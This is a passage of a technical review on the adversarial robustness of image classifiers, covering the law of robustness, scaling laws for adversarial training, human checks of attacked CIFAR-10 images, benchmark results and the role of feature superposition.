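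A rough calculation shows that the minimum L explains little of this vulnerability. Once the average colour is subtracted, a typical CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14, so the usual L2 budget of 0.5 is about 3.6% of that length. Within this budget, a function with L = 2 (in units where images have length 1) could change its output by at most 0.07, and moving a score from +1 to 0 would need an L of about 28. The formula requires an L that high only in networks with fewer than about 200,000 parameters, so the fragility of a network with 36.5 million parameters must have another source.

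L measures the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and that slope may occur far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data perfectly while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

For ImageNet the shortfall looks much larger, but its size depends on how d is defined. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so images probably lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than they have pixels. For some curved surfaces, the law has been proved with the surface's dimension as d. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of this dimension of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet. These may be too low for this purpose, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

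"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" assumed an effective dimension for ImageNet a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and concluded that a robust network would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The largest robustly trained networks then had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so the paper suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small. This estimate used 14 million images, the size of the full ImageNet collection. With the 1.28 million images of the usual task, the same reasoning gives about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ parameters. With an effective dimension of 40, it gives only 5 × 10⁷, about twice the size of ResNet-50. The reasoning can therefore imply that ImageNet networks are thousands of times too small or already large enough, depending on the dimension assumed.

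Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST provide a partial check. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between 10⁶ and 10⁷. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative, partly because the experiments measured robustness to L∞ attacks on test images, while the theorem concerns L2 slopes and training error.

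*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with every constant explicit, though not optimised. Its lower bound on L is √(nd/p) multiplied by at most 1/512, and logarithmic factors reduce it further. With these constants, the law guarantees only L ≥ 0.17 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which is no restriction in practice. The theorem establishes how the required size grows with n and d, but the thresholds above are guesses about where that growth begins to matter.

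### How well the assumptions fit real images

The theorem needs noisy labels. Without noise, a class with few parameters might happen to contain a smooth function that classifies everything correctly, and no lower bound on size could hold. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) cites an estimate that about 3.3% of labels in widely used datasets are wrong. If errors at that rate were random flips between +1 and −1, σ² would be about 0.13, and a smooth fit would need 0.13nd parameters instead of nd. For CIFAR-10 that is 20 million parameters, fewer than a WideResNet-28-10 has.

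The law also depends on the noise assumption, so it does not apply to a network, whatever its size, if training stops before the network memorises the noise.

The law also requires bounded weights. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that can fit at least three quarters of a set of random labels, far more smoothly than the law would allow. The network encodes an enormous list of functions in that one parameter, so it is not a model for practical networks.

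Such tricks fail in two-layer networks with the most common kinds of unit. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved the law, up to a logarithmic factor, for piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, which replace negative sums with zero. Each of these units puts a crease in the function along a flat surface. Creases on different surfaces cannot cancel, so a function with Lipschitz constant L cannot have a crease sharper than 2L, however large the weights. The bound depends on the number of distinct creases, so duplicating existing units does not relax it.

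Bubeck and Sellke show that in a network where most weights are zero, the number of nonzero weights replaces the parameter count p in their law, up to a logarithmic factor. Training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the law.

Isoperimetry is the hardest assumption to check, and the factor d comes from it. Wu and colleagues dropped it and allowed any distribution of inputs within a bounded region. For such inputs the general limit on how far a function strays from its average is

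P( |f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −t² / (2D²L²) )

where D is the diameter of the region. The exponent no longer contains d, and the rest of the proof then gives only L ≥ √(n/p), up to constants. Order n parameters might therefore be enough for a smooth fit: 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 1.28 million for ImageNet, which every network in the table exceeds. Wu and colleagues consider this closer to practice, where networks with about 10⁶ parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly and networks with 10⁷ to 10⁸ can fit ImageNet. But their bound has to hold for the easiest distributions as well as the hardest, so it does not show that order n is enough for natural images.

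They also proved that L must be at least of order n^(1/d) no matter how many parameters a network has, because some noisy points must lie close together when a bounded region contains enough of them. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this bound has no effect unless the effective dimension is very small.

Peter shows that the factor d still appears under weaker conditions than isoperimetry. The probability of a deviation need only fall exponentially with its size, rather than with the square of its size, provided that p is not too large relative to n. The law also holds for mixtures whose components concentrate to different degrees, for functions with several outputs, and for some kinds of dependent data. It is still unknown how closely collections of photographs meet any of these conditions.

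### Distance to the decision boundary

The Lipschitz constant is an awkward measure for a classifier. Multiplying all class scores by 100 multiplies L by 100 but changes no prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replaced it with class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently:

S(f) = E[ h(x) ], where h(x) = inf { ‖x − z‖₂ : f(z) ≠ f(x) }

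This is close to what an attacker cares about, because h(x) is the size of the smallest successful L2 perturbation.

Their theorem covers finite classes of classifiers, and p is here the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. Suppose a classifier's training error is clearly lower than the best error any member of the class can achieve on new data. Then, under isoperimetry and mild regularity conditions, its class stability is at most of order √(p/(nd)) when p is at least n. If p is near n, the average distance to the boundary is at most about 1/√d, which is tiny. It can be of order 1 only when p approaches nd. A network with 32-bit weights belongs to a finite class in which each weight adds about 22 to the logarithm, so the result applies to real networks, with a somewhat larger constant in the bound.

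For classes with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues had to use a stricter measure, the average lead of the winning score divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores. This measure is never larger than class stability, so a low value does not prove that the boundary is close.

They then measured how stability changes with width. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers, 128 to 2,048 units wide, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. All reached at least 99% training accuracy except the narrowest eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, which they left out because it had not done so after 400 passes through the data. For each test image, they ran several L2 attacks and recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction, up to a limit of 2.0.

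On CIFAR-10, stability rose with width and then levelled off. On MNIST, four-layer networks also became more stable with width, but eight-layer networks at first became less stable. Von Berg and colleagues traced this drop in stability to training time. The narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy and the widest only two, and extra training pushes the decision boundary further from the training images. When every network trained for seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. It also rose at large widths when they extended the range to 16,384 units.

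These results support the predicted direction, but not the threshold at nd. The networks were also weak classifiers by current standards, and the fully connected ones scored only about 50% on CIFAR-10 test images. Even in the wider networks, attacks within the limit of 2.0 succeeded on more than 90% of images, so the greater average distance did not make these networks robust to attacks of that size.

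Another experiment tested the role of isoperimetry with artificial Gaussian data. When the data were tightly concentrated, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as it had on CIFAR-10. When the data were more spread out, stability did not rise steadily and fell in the widest networks. The range of widths was small and the task was simple, but the result suggests that the benefit of network size depends on the data.

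### New images, other models and the training objective

Under the law's assumptions, a network must be large to fit noisy data smoothly, but the law does not guarantee that a large network will be smooth, or robust on images it has not seen. Bubeck and Sellke described the relation between the law and robust test error as an open problem.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, addressed part of it. If a function has training error R and Lipschitz constant L, an attacker with L2 budget ε can raise its training error to at most (√R + Lε)². On new data, however, the error cannot fall below the noise level σ². The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

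σ² − (√R + Lε)²

With σ² = 0.13, a perfect fit and Lε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.12. A smooth function that has memorised noise will therefore look more robust on its training images than it is on new ones. More and colleagues also derived lower bounds on L from this gap. The bound is again of order n^(1/d) over all functions, but it depends on the budget among functions with low robust error. Neither bound includes the number of parameters, and the work has no experiments, so it does not yet connect network size to robust test accuracy.

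A network may need far more parameters to be robust on new images than on its training set. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a moderately large network can be robust on its training data, but that robustness on new data can require a size exponential in the input dimension d, even when a flat boundary separates the classes. This is a worst-case result, and natural images may be much easier.

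Whether nd parameters are enough also depends on the model. In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) analysed two simplified kinds of network. The first, a random features model, has fixed random weights in its first layer, and training adjusts only the last layer. They proved that, for many common activation functions, this model's sensitivity to small input changes grows at least as fast as the sixth root of n, however many units it has. The second, a neural tangent kernel model, approximates a two-layer network whose weights stay close to their random starting values. This model becomes robust once p exceeds about nd if its activation function is even, meaning that the function gives the same output for a number and its negative.

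Even if a network is large enough to represent a smooth fit, training may produce a different one. According to *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025), when perturbed images are harder to fit than clean ones, a network trained only to minimise error on clean images will favour simple features over the more complex robust ones. *The Cost of Robustness* finds that capacity is not the obstacle if the perturbation radius is small compared with the distance between differently labelled training points. Keeping predictions constant within that radius of each point then takes about as many parameters as fitting the points alone.

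## What happens to robustness as networks grow

A larger network can fit its training data with a smoother function, but standard training mostly does not produce one, and networks of very different sizes all fail against strong white-box attacks. Larger networks are more robust when trained adversarially, but the gains diminish as size increases, and changes to the training data or method can matter as much as size.

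### Standard training

In early tests by Mądry and colleagues, enlarging networks trained only on clean images made them more resistant to the one-step attack, especially at small perturbation budgets. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) confirms the effect but attributes it to the wider networks' smaller gradients, which made attacks that follow the gradient of the usual loss less effective. Small gradients did not hinder an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which sets up the search for a perturbation as a different optimisation problem, and the wider networks were no more robust against it. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also casts doubt on the benefit of size. Among ImageNet networks between half and twice the normal size, all trained only on clean images, an intermediate size was the most robust.

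Stronger attacks remove the apparent benefit of size. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) compares two undefended networks on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs. ResNet-18 identified 95.0% of clean images correctly, and ResNet-152, which has about five times as many parameters, identified 95.8%. Both scored 0% under AutoAttack, with a budget of about 8/255 and 1,024 test images. Small gradients did not protect ResNet-152 either. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, made it misclassify all but 0.2% of the images.

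Two networks that both score zero could still differ in how easily they break. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, used a measure that has no such floor, the susceptibility ratio:

ψ = | h(x) − h(x + δ) | / | δ |

Here h(x) is the network's output for image x, and δ is a perturbation optimized over five gradient steps to change the output as much as possible. The bars denote the root mean square of the entries. Kent took the geometric mean of ψ over many images and attack sizes. The networks were plain stacks of convolutional layers trained on Food-101, a set of food photographs in 101 classes. The width of each layer is its number of channels.

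| Layers | 32 channels | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 579 | 610 | 587 | 577 |
| 4 | 1,470 | 1,658 | 1,632 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 2,224 | 2,537 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 2,361 | 2,401 | 2,485 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 3,163 | 3,019 | 2,988 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 2,046 | 2,214 | 3,103 | 2,472 |

Increasing depth from 2 to 32 layers makes the output about five times as sensitive at every width. Increasing width from 32 to 256 channels changes the ratio by at most 21%, although it multiplies the number of weights in most layers by 64. Kent's explanation is that each layer can enlarge the perturbation it receives from the previous one, so a perturbation of size |δ| grows to roughly |δ|e^(λl) after l layers. In one test on ResNet-18, perturbations grew 747-fold over 18 layers, or about 1.44 times per layer.

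Depth matters much less in residual networks such as ResNet, where a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. The ratio was 847 for ResNet-152 and 781 for ResNet-18. Like the Lipschitz constant, the ratio depends on the scale of the scores. But Kent found a correlation of −0.91 between the ratio and accuracy under attack at one attack size, so it tracks vulnerability in these networks.

In Kent's plain networks, adding parameters by increasing depth generally reduced robustness, and adding them by increasing width made little difference. This is evidence against the idea that standard networks are fragile because they have too few parameters.

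### The size that adversarial training needs

Adversarial training gives a different result, which Mądry and colleagues first showed clearly on MNIST. They started with a network of two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled the number of filters and units. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range.

Even small networks learned to read the digits under standard training, but under adversarial training with PGD they gave the same answer for every image. An attacker cannot change the prediction of such a network, but the prediction is right only about 10% of the time. Robust accuracy jumped from this level at roughly 200,000 parameters. The smallest network had about 13,000 parameters, and doubling its width twice brings it to roughly 200,000, because doubling the width of two adjacent layers quadruples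 the weights between them.

The small networks' collapse shows that adversarial training needs more capacity than standard training. There may still be a robust solution at the smaller size that training failed to find.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide. In both datasets they studied, the loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew. Perturbations also transferred less well between larger networks.

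Increasing size did not make networks robust if they were trained only against the one-step attack. At large perturbation budgets, these networks just learned to recognise the narrow set of images that the attack produces. This is a reason for caution about the earlier ImageNet experiments in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, where adversarially trained networks of twice the normal size were almost as accurate on one-step attacks as on clean images. Larger networks in those experiments were usually more robust to multi-step attacks too.

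### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

By 2024, robust networks for CIFAR-10 had hundreds of millions of parameters, and the best still failed on more than a quarter of attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether even larger networks, more training images or more computing power would eliminate these failures.

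They adversarially trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters, using the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to produce up to 100 million artificial ones. With few exceptions, each network was trained on each image only once. Seven generator settings gave images of different quality, measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero when the two match. FIDs ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65.

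Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss L on test images, which combines performance on clean images and under a 40-step PGD attack:

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where B′ = B(1 + FID)^v and E′ = E(1 + FID)^u

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term is the part of L due to the network's limited size, and it shrinks towards zero as N grows. The second is the part due to the limited number of images. The third, E′, remains however large the network and dataset become. With perfect artificial images (FID = 0), the formula reduces to L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

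The researchers estimated most of the constants from 40 runs with the best generator, and the two quality exponents, u and v, from three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted the loss for two generators not used in the fit. It fitted poorly when they included the worst generator, but a more flexible formula covering all seven led to similar conclusions.

The law of robustness is unlikely to explain why larger networks did better here. It concerns networks that memorise noisy labels, and a network trained on each image only once has little chance to memorise the labels.

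Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computing, a larger network means fewer images. The loss is lowest when a 1% increase in either network size or the number of images would reduce it equally. This makes the best network size proportional to C^(β/(α+β)), where C is the number of operations. The fitted exponent is 0.48 for good images, so with ten times the computing power, the best network is about 3.0 times as large and the best dataset about 3.3 times as large. For the worst images, a simpler estimate gave an exponent of 0.73, so more of the extra computing should go into network size, because adding poor images helps little.

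By this standard, the previous leading WideResNet, with 267 million parameters, was too large. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.69%, while a network of 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, reached 71.59%. Halving the best size and training for longer takes only about 10% more computing, so the exact size is not critical. With a larger computing budget and 500 million training samples, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, then a record, with 93.68% accuracy on clean images.

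Further growth looks much less promising. Even with perfect artificial images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network took just over 10²¹ operations. With an exponent of 0.48, a billion times as much computing would require a network about 20,000 times as large. That network would have several trillion parameters to sort images of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes.

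These figures extrapolate more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the training runs used to fit the formula. They also apply only to WideResNets trained with one method, so a better method could change every constant in the formula. They are still good evidence that enlarging current networks is a very inefficient way to make them robust.

### How people did on the images that defeated the network

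A plateau at 90% might come from an error in the formula, or some attacked images might have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record-setting network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to classify the attacked versions and rated their confidence as high or low. The people then did the same for the clean versions.

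On average, the three people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the clean versions. If they had been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, which is close to the predicted plateau.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants named its original class, or one did so with high confidence. They judged the other 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, most participants made the same mistake as the network, and the picture often seemed to show an object of the wrong class. The rest of the invalid images showed nothing clear. An error should not count against a network if the image's true class has changed. Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

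The test was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The estimate of human performance also relies on 7,371 answers that were assumed rather than collected. Some of the errors are unrelated to the attack, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and people misread some of the clean ones too. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the figures do not measure how people would perform against attacks aimed directly at them.

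The agreement between the plateau and the human score could therefore be partly luck. It is more certain that some attacked images are invalid, which fits Gaziv and colleagues' finding that perturbations from robust networks can change what people see. But invalid images account for only 28% of the network's errors. The other 1,902 errors, 19% of the test set, were on images that passed a fairly lenient readability test.

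### The best results and their cost in clean accuracy

The record has risen only slightly since. The table lists the leading RobustBench entries in mid-2026 according to Bunzel, whose survey found no entry newer than 2024. The last column shows how much less accurate adversarially trained networks are on clean images, on average, than the same or a closely related architecture with standard training.

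| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Average loss of clean accuracy, all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

Robustness falls quickly and becomes harder to achieve as the task gets more difficult, as results on CIFAR-100 show. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. The CIFAR-10 leader at 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16, the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network. It adds MeanSparse, a step after training that makes the network's features sparser, so its 1.6-point lead over their result did not require a larger architecture.

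A different architecture, the vision transformer, has reached almost the same robustness. It cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025), the larger network, ViT-L/2, reached a robust accuracy of 74.97% and a clean accuracy of 95.76% on CIFAR-10. The smaller ViT-B/2 reached a robust accuracy of 71.31% with about a third as many parameters as the WideResNet that had scored 70.69%.

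Wu, Song and colleagues also varied network size and training length separately. The relative training times in the next table are based on their training speeds. Each step took 3.25 times as long for the larger network as for the smaller one.

| Network | Training length (epochs) | Relative training cost | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 1 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
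| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | 3.3 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 3 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 16 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Training the small network for longer gained 1.2 points and using the larger network gained 0.9, each with about three times the original compute. The best result needed both, which matches the scaling law, where size and the amount of training have to grow together.

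The choice of training images had a much bigger effect than either. ViT-B/2 scored 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack when it trained only on the real CIFAR-10 images. With no change in size, it scored 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images were artificial, and its clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%. A network that looks too small to be robust may therefore only need more training data.

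Robust networks also lose less clean accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, those published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on clean images and those published in 2024 averaged 77.4%, though the best standard network scores 91.0%. It is unclear how much of this improvement is due to size, because architectures and training methods changed along with the number of parameters. Larger datasets cannot be the main reason, since 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries used no extra training data. The estimates of accuracy loss are also approximate, because Bunzel had to compare 94 of the 184 networks with a related architecture.

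### Size and perturbations that ignore the network

Outside adversarial training, one large comparison does find a strong benefit from size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 ImageNet classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the change, and averaged it over six kinds of change. The best straight-line fit was

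attack success rate (%) = 141.18 − 13.39 log₁₀(number of parameters)

so the rate falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The formula gives 42% for ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, and 20% for a network with 1.1 billion. The most robust network of about that size, DINOv2-G, did considerably better than the formula, at 10.3%.

The six kinds of change were random shifts in colour or brightness, two families of geometric patterns laid over the image, pasted objects, common corruptions such as noise and blur, and artistic renditions of the same objects. Many are easy to see, and none depends on the network being tested, so the results are closer to measuring robustness to random noise than robustness to a worst-case attack.

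Networks can be good at one and very bad at the other, as Szegedy and colleagues already found on MNIST. A classifier could fail on only 10% of these images and still have a robust accuracy of 0% under AutoAttack. The slope of 13 points is therefore no basis for predicting how networks would perform under a white-box attack. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

Even for fixed changes, the effect of size is hard to isolate because larger networks usually train on more images. Across the 36 networks, the correlation between size and number of training images was 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both together, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in images with a gain of only 0.5. When they fitted the number of images alone, a tenfold increase was associated with a gain of 3.2 points.

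This adjustment accounts for the number of training images but not for their quality, the architecture or the training objective, which also differ between small and large networks. The DINOv2 networks were trained on 142 million carefully selected images and did slightly better than networks trained on about 155 times as many. The cleanest evidence for an effect of size comes from the four DINOv2 networks, which range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters and used the same dataset. The larger ones were more robust.

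Training can also change robustness to fixed perturbations without any increase in network size. Zimmerli and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 for three more passes through ImageNet, with a geometric pattern over half of the images. In a ten-class test with similar patterns, the network was very vulnerable before this training, but afterwards it was one of the two networks closest to human performance. Six people stayed above 93% accuracy even with the heaviest pattern. The improvement carried over to patterns of other shapes, but not to unfamiliar colours.

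### Where the parameters sit

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ in width, depth, and how they divide their units between early and late layers. Researchers do not agree on which shape is best under adversarial training. Kent found that depth increases fragility and notes that this conflicts with earlier work by Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), who found deeper networks more robust than wider ones. The two results may be compatible, because Kent's finding came from plain stacks of layers after standard training, while Huang, Lu and colleagues studied residual networks, in which Kent also found that depth did little harm.

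The effect of width is also ambiguous. Kent cites Wu, Chen and colleagues (2021), who closely linked robust accuracy to how stable a network's predictions are under perturbation. A wider network can become more accurate on clean images without its predictions becoming more stable, so accuracy and stability are worth measuring separately.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that extra parameters can even reduce robustness. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang's group varied the width and depth of adversarially trained networks, and that robustness sometimes improved when they reduced the capacity of the last stage. A stage is a group of layers that work at the same image resolution. In ResNet-18, the last of the four stages holds about three quarters of the parameters, so the total count depends mostly on a part of the network where more capacity may not help.

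Ye and colleagues examined whether the order in which a network gains parameters also matters. Their method, GRAPE, starts with a ResNet-18 whose eight blocks have a quarter of their usual internal width, and widens one block at a time during adversarial training. Each step makes a block about 15% wider, so ten steps restore it to full width. The new units start with outgoing weights of zero, so adding them does not disturb what the network has already learned.

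To decide which block to widen, GRAPE computes a score for each one:

u = r / d

Here d is the block's current internal width, and r is the effective rank of its output on attacked images. Effective rank measures how many directions the outputs use. It is 50 if they spread evenly over 50 directions, and close to 1 if they lie almost entirely along one. A block with a high score produces varied outputs from few internal units, so GRAPE adds more units to it.

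The method also adds a stabilising term to the training loss, which favours weights that work about equally well after small changes. Ye and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. All five networks in the table need almost the same computation to classify an image.

| Training method | Relative number of parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
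|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilising term only | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilising term, growth in a fixed order | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| GRAPE (stabilising term and guided growth) | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

GRAPE beat ordinary adversarial training by 5.2 points with 21% fewer parameters. But the stabilising term alone gave 4.35 of those points in a fixed-size network.

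Ye and colleagues regard growth in a fixed order as the clearest evidence that the path of training matters, because it ends with the same architecture as ordinary training. They compare its 56.52% with 51.70% for ordinary training without the stabilising term. The fair comparison is with the 56.05% that ordinary training reached with that term, which leaves a gain of 0.47 points, or 47 of the 10,000 test images. Two runs of the same method could easily differ by that much. Growth without the stabilising term gained a more convincing 1.6 points with a quarter fewer parameters.

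Ye and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower than reported. They also tested only one architecture on one dataset. Even so, the two networks in the table with the fewest parameters were more robust than the full-size network after ordinary adversarial training.

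## More features than dimensions

A network can have many parameters and still have too few dimensions to keep its features apart. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. Some researchers think this crowding is why small perturbations are so effective. The evidence for this is good in small artificial networks but much weaker in image classifiers.

### How features share a layer

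A feature is a property of the input that a layer represents, such as fur or a curved edge. Suppose that each feature i has its own direction vᵢ in a layer of d units, where vᵢ is a list of d numbers scaled to length 1. The layer's activations h are then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature in the current image:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

The next layer can read feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ, which gives

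vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. Each vⱼ · vᵢ is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is zero when they are perpendicular. When a layer encodes more than d features (superposition), some interference is unavoidable.

Features that share dimensions need not interfere much with one another. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, ignoring the sign. If ten other features are present at full strength (aᵢ = 1), their contributions partly cancel and shift a feature's readout by about 0.14, which a threshold can remove. If 1,000 are present, the shift is about 1.4, which is larger than the signal. A network can therefore use more features than dimensions only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images.

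Others had suggested that networks do this, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in trained networks and proposed the link to adversarial examples. Their toy network squeezes a list of features x through a narrow layer and tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and a negative bias b also removes small positive interference. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept only the two most important features when all of them were usually present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

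### How an attack adds up the interference

Without superposition, the weights connecting the inputs to the first output of the toy network are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With it, they are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, not a perturbation budget. When inputs are sparse, few of the small weights matter. But an attacker can slightly raise every input with a positive weight and lower every input with a negative one, so that every change increases the output. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to pixels.

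Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best such attack for a linear network with a narrow middle layer. The network computes h = Wₑx and gives class c the score w_c · h. The lead of a wrong class k over the true class j is (w_k − w_j) · h. A perturbation δ changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the lead by

(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a given L2 size, a dot product is largest when its two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

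δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The network maps input i to a direction vᵢ in the middle layer, and the attacker changes that input in proportion to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j). The attacker also changes inputs unrelated to either class if their directions overlap with w_k − w_j.

An example network has four inputs, one for each of four classes, and the true label is the class with the largest input. Its middle layer has two units, in which the four classes have directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The network uses the same directions to write the inputs into the layer and to read the classes out of it.

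| | Class 1 (0°) | Class 2 (90°) | Class 3 (180°) | Class 4 (270°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
| Perturbation | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Perturbed input | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Perturbed score | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.38 | −0.42 |

The network now outputs class 2, although the first input is still the largest. Half of the change in the lead comes from inputs 3 and 4, which belong to neither class. With four units and four perpendicular directions, each score would equal its input. The network would then output class 2 only if the second input exceeded the first, which would also change the true label.

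This network also makes mistakes without an attacker. It assigns (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0) to class 2, because the third input cancels half of the first. Such mistakes are rare if inputs are sparse, because opposite classes are then seldom present together.

In the example, the smallest L2 change that flips the network's answer is 0.10, and the smallest that changes the true label is 0.14, so superposition helps the attacker by a factor of √2. In general, when M directions are spread evenly through d dimensions, an attack along a given direction in the layer is √(M/d) times as effective as it would be with perpendicular directions. For 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions, this factor is only 1.4, far too small on its own to explain why imperceptible changes fool ImageNet classifiers.

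Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that the effect compounds because features disturbed in one layer disturb those in the next. Growth by a factor of 1.4 at every layer would be more than enough to make a small disturbance large. Kent measured growth of about that size in ResNet-18, but the measurements do not separate interference from other causes.

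### Tests in small networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with perturbations of up to 10% of the average input length. Ordinary gradient attacks worked poorly because the outputs stayed at zero for most inputs, so the researchers calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

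Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 units. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature was present in the data from 100% to 10% of the time, and added noise before the attack so that gradients were available. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the feature directions matters as well as their number.

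Using a larger version of the worked example, Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes and the width of the middle layer. They did not vary feature sparsity because that would change the data as well as the network. The perturbations PGD found closely matched the formula's predictions, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

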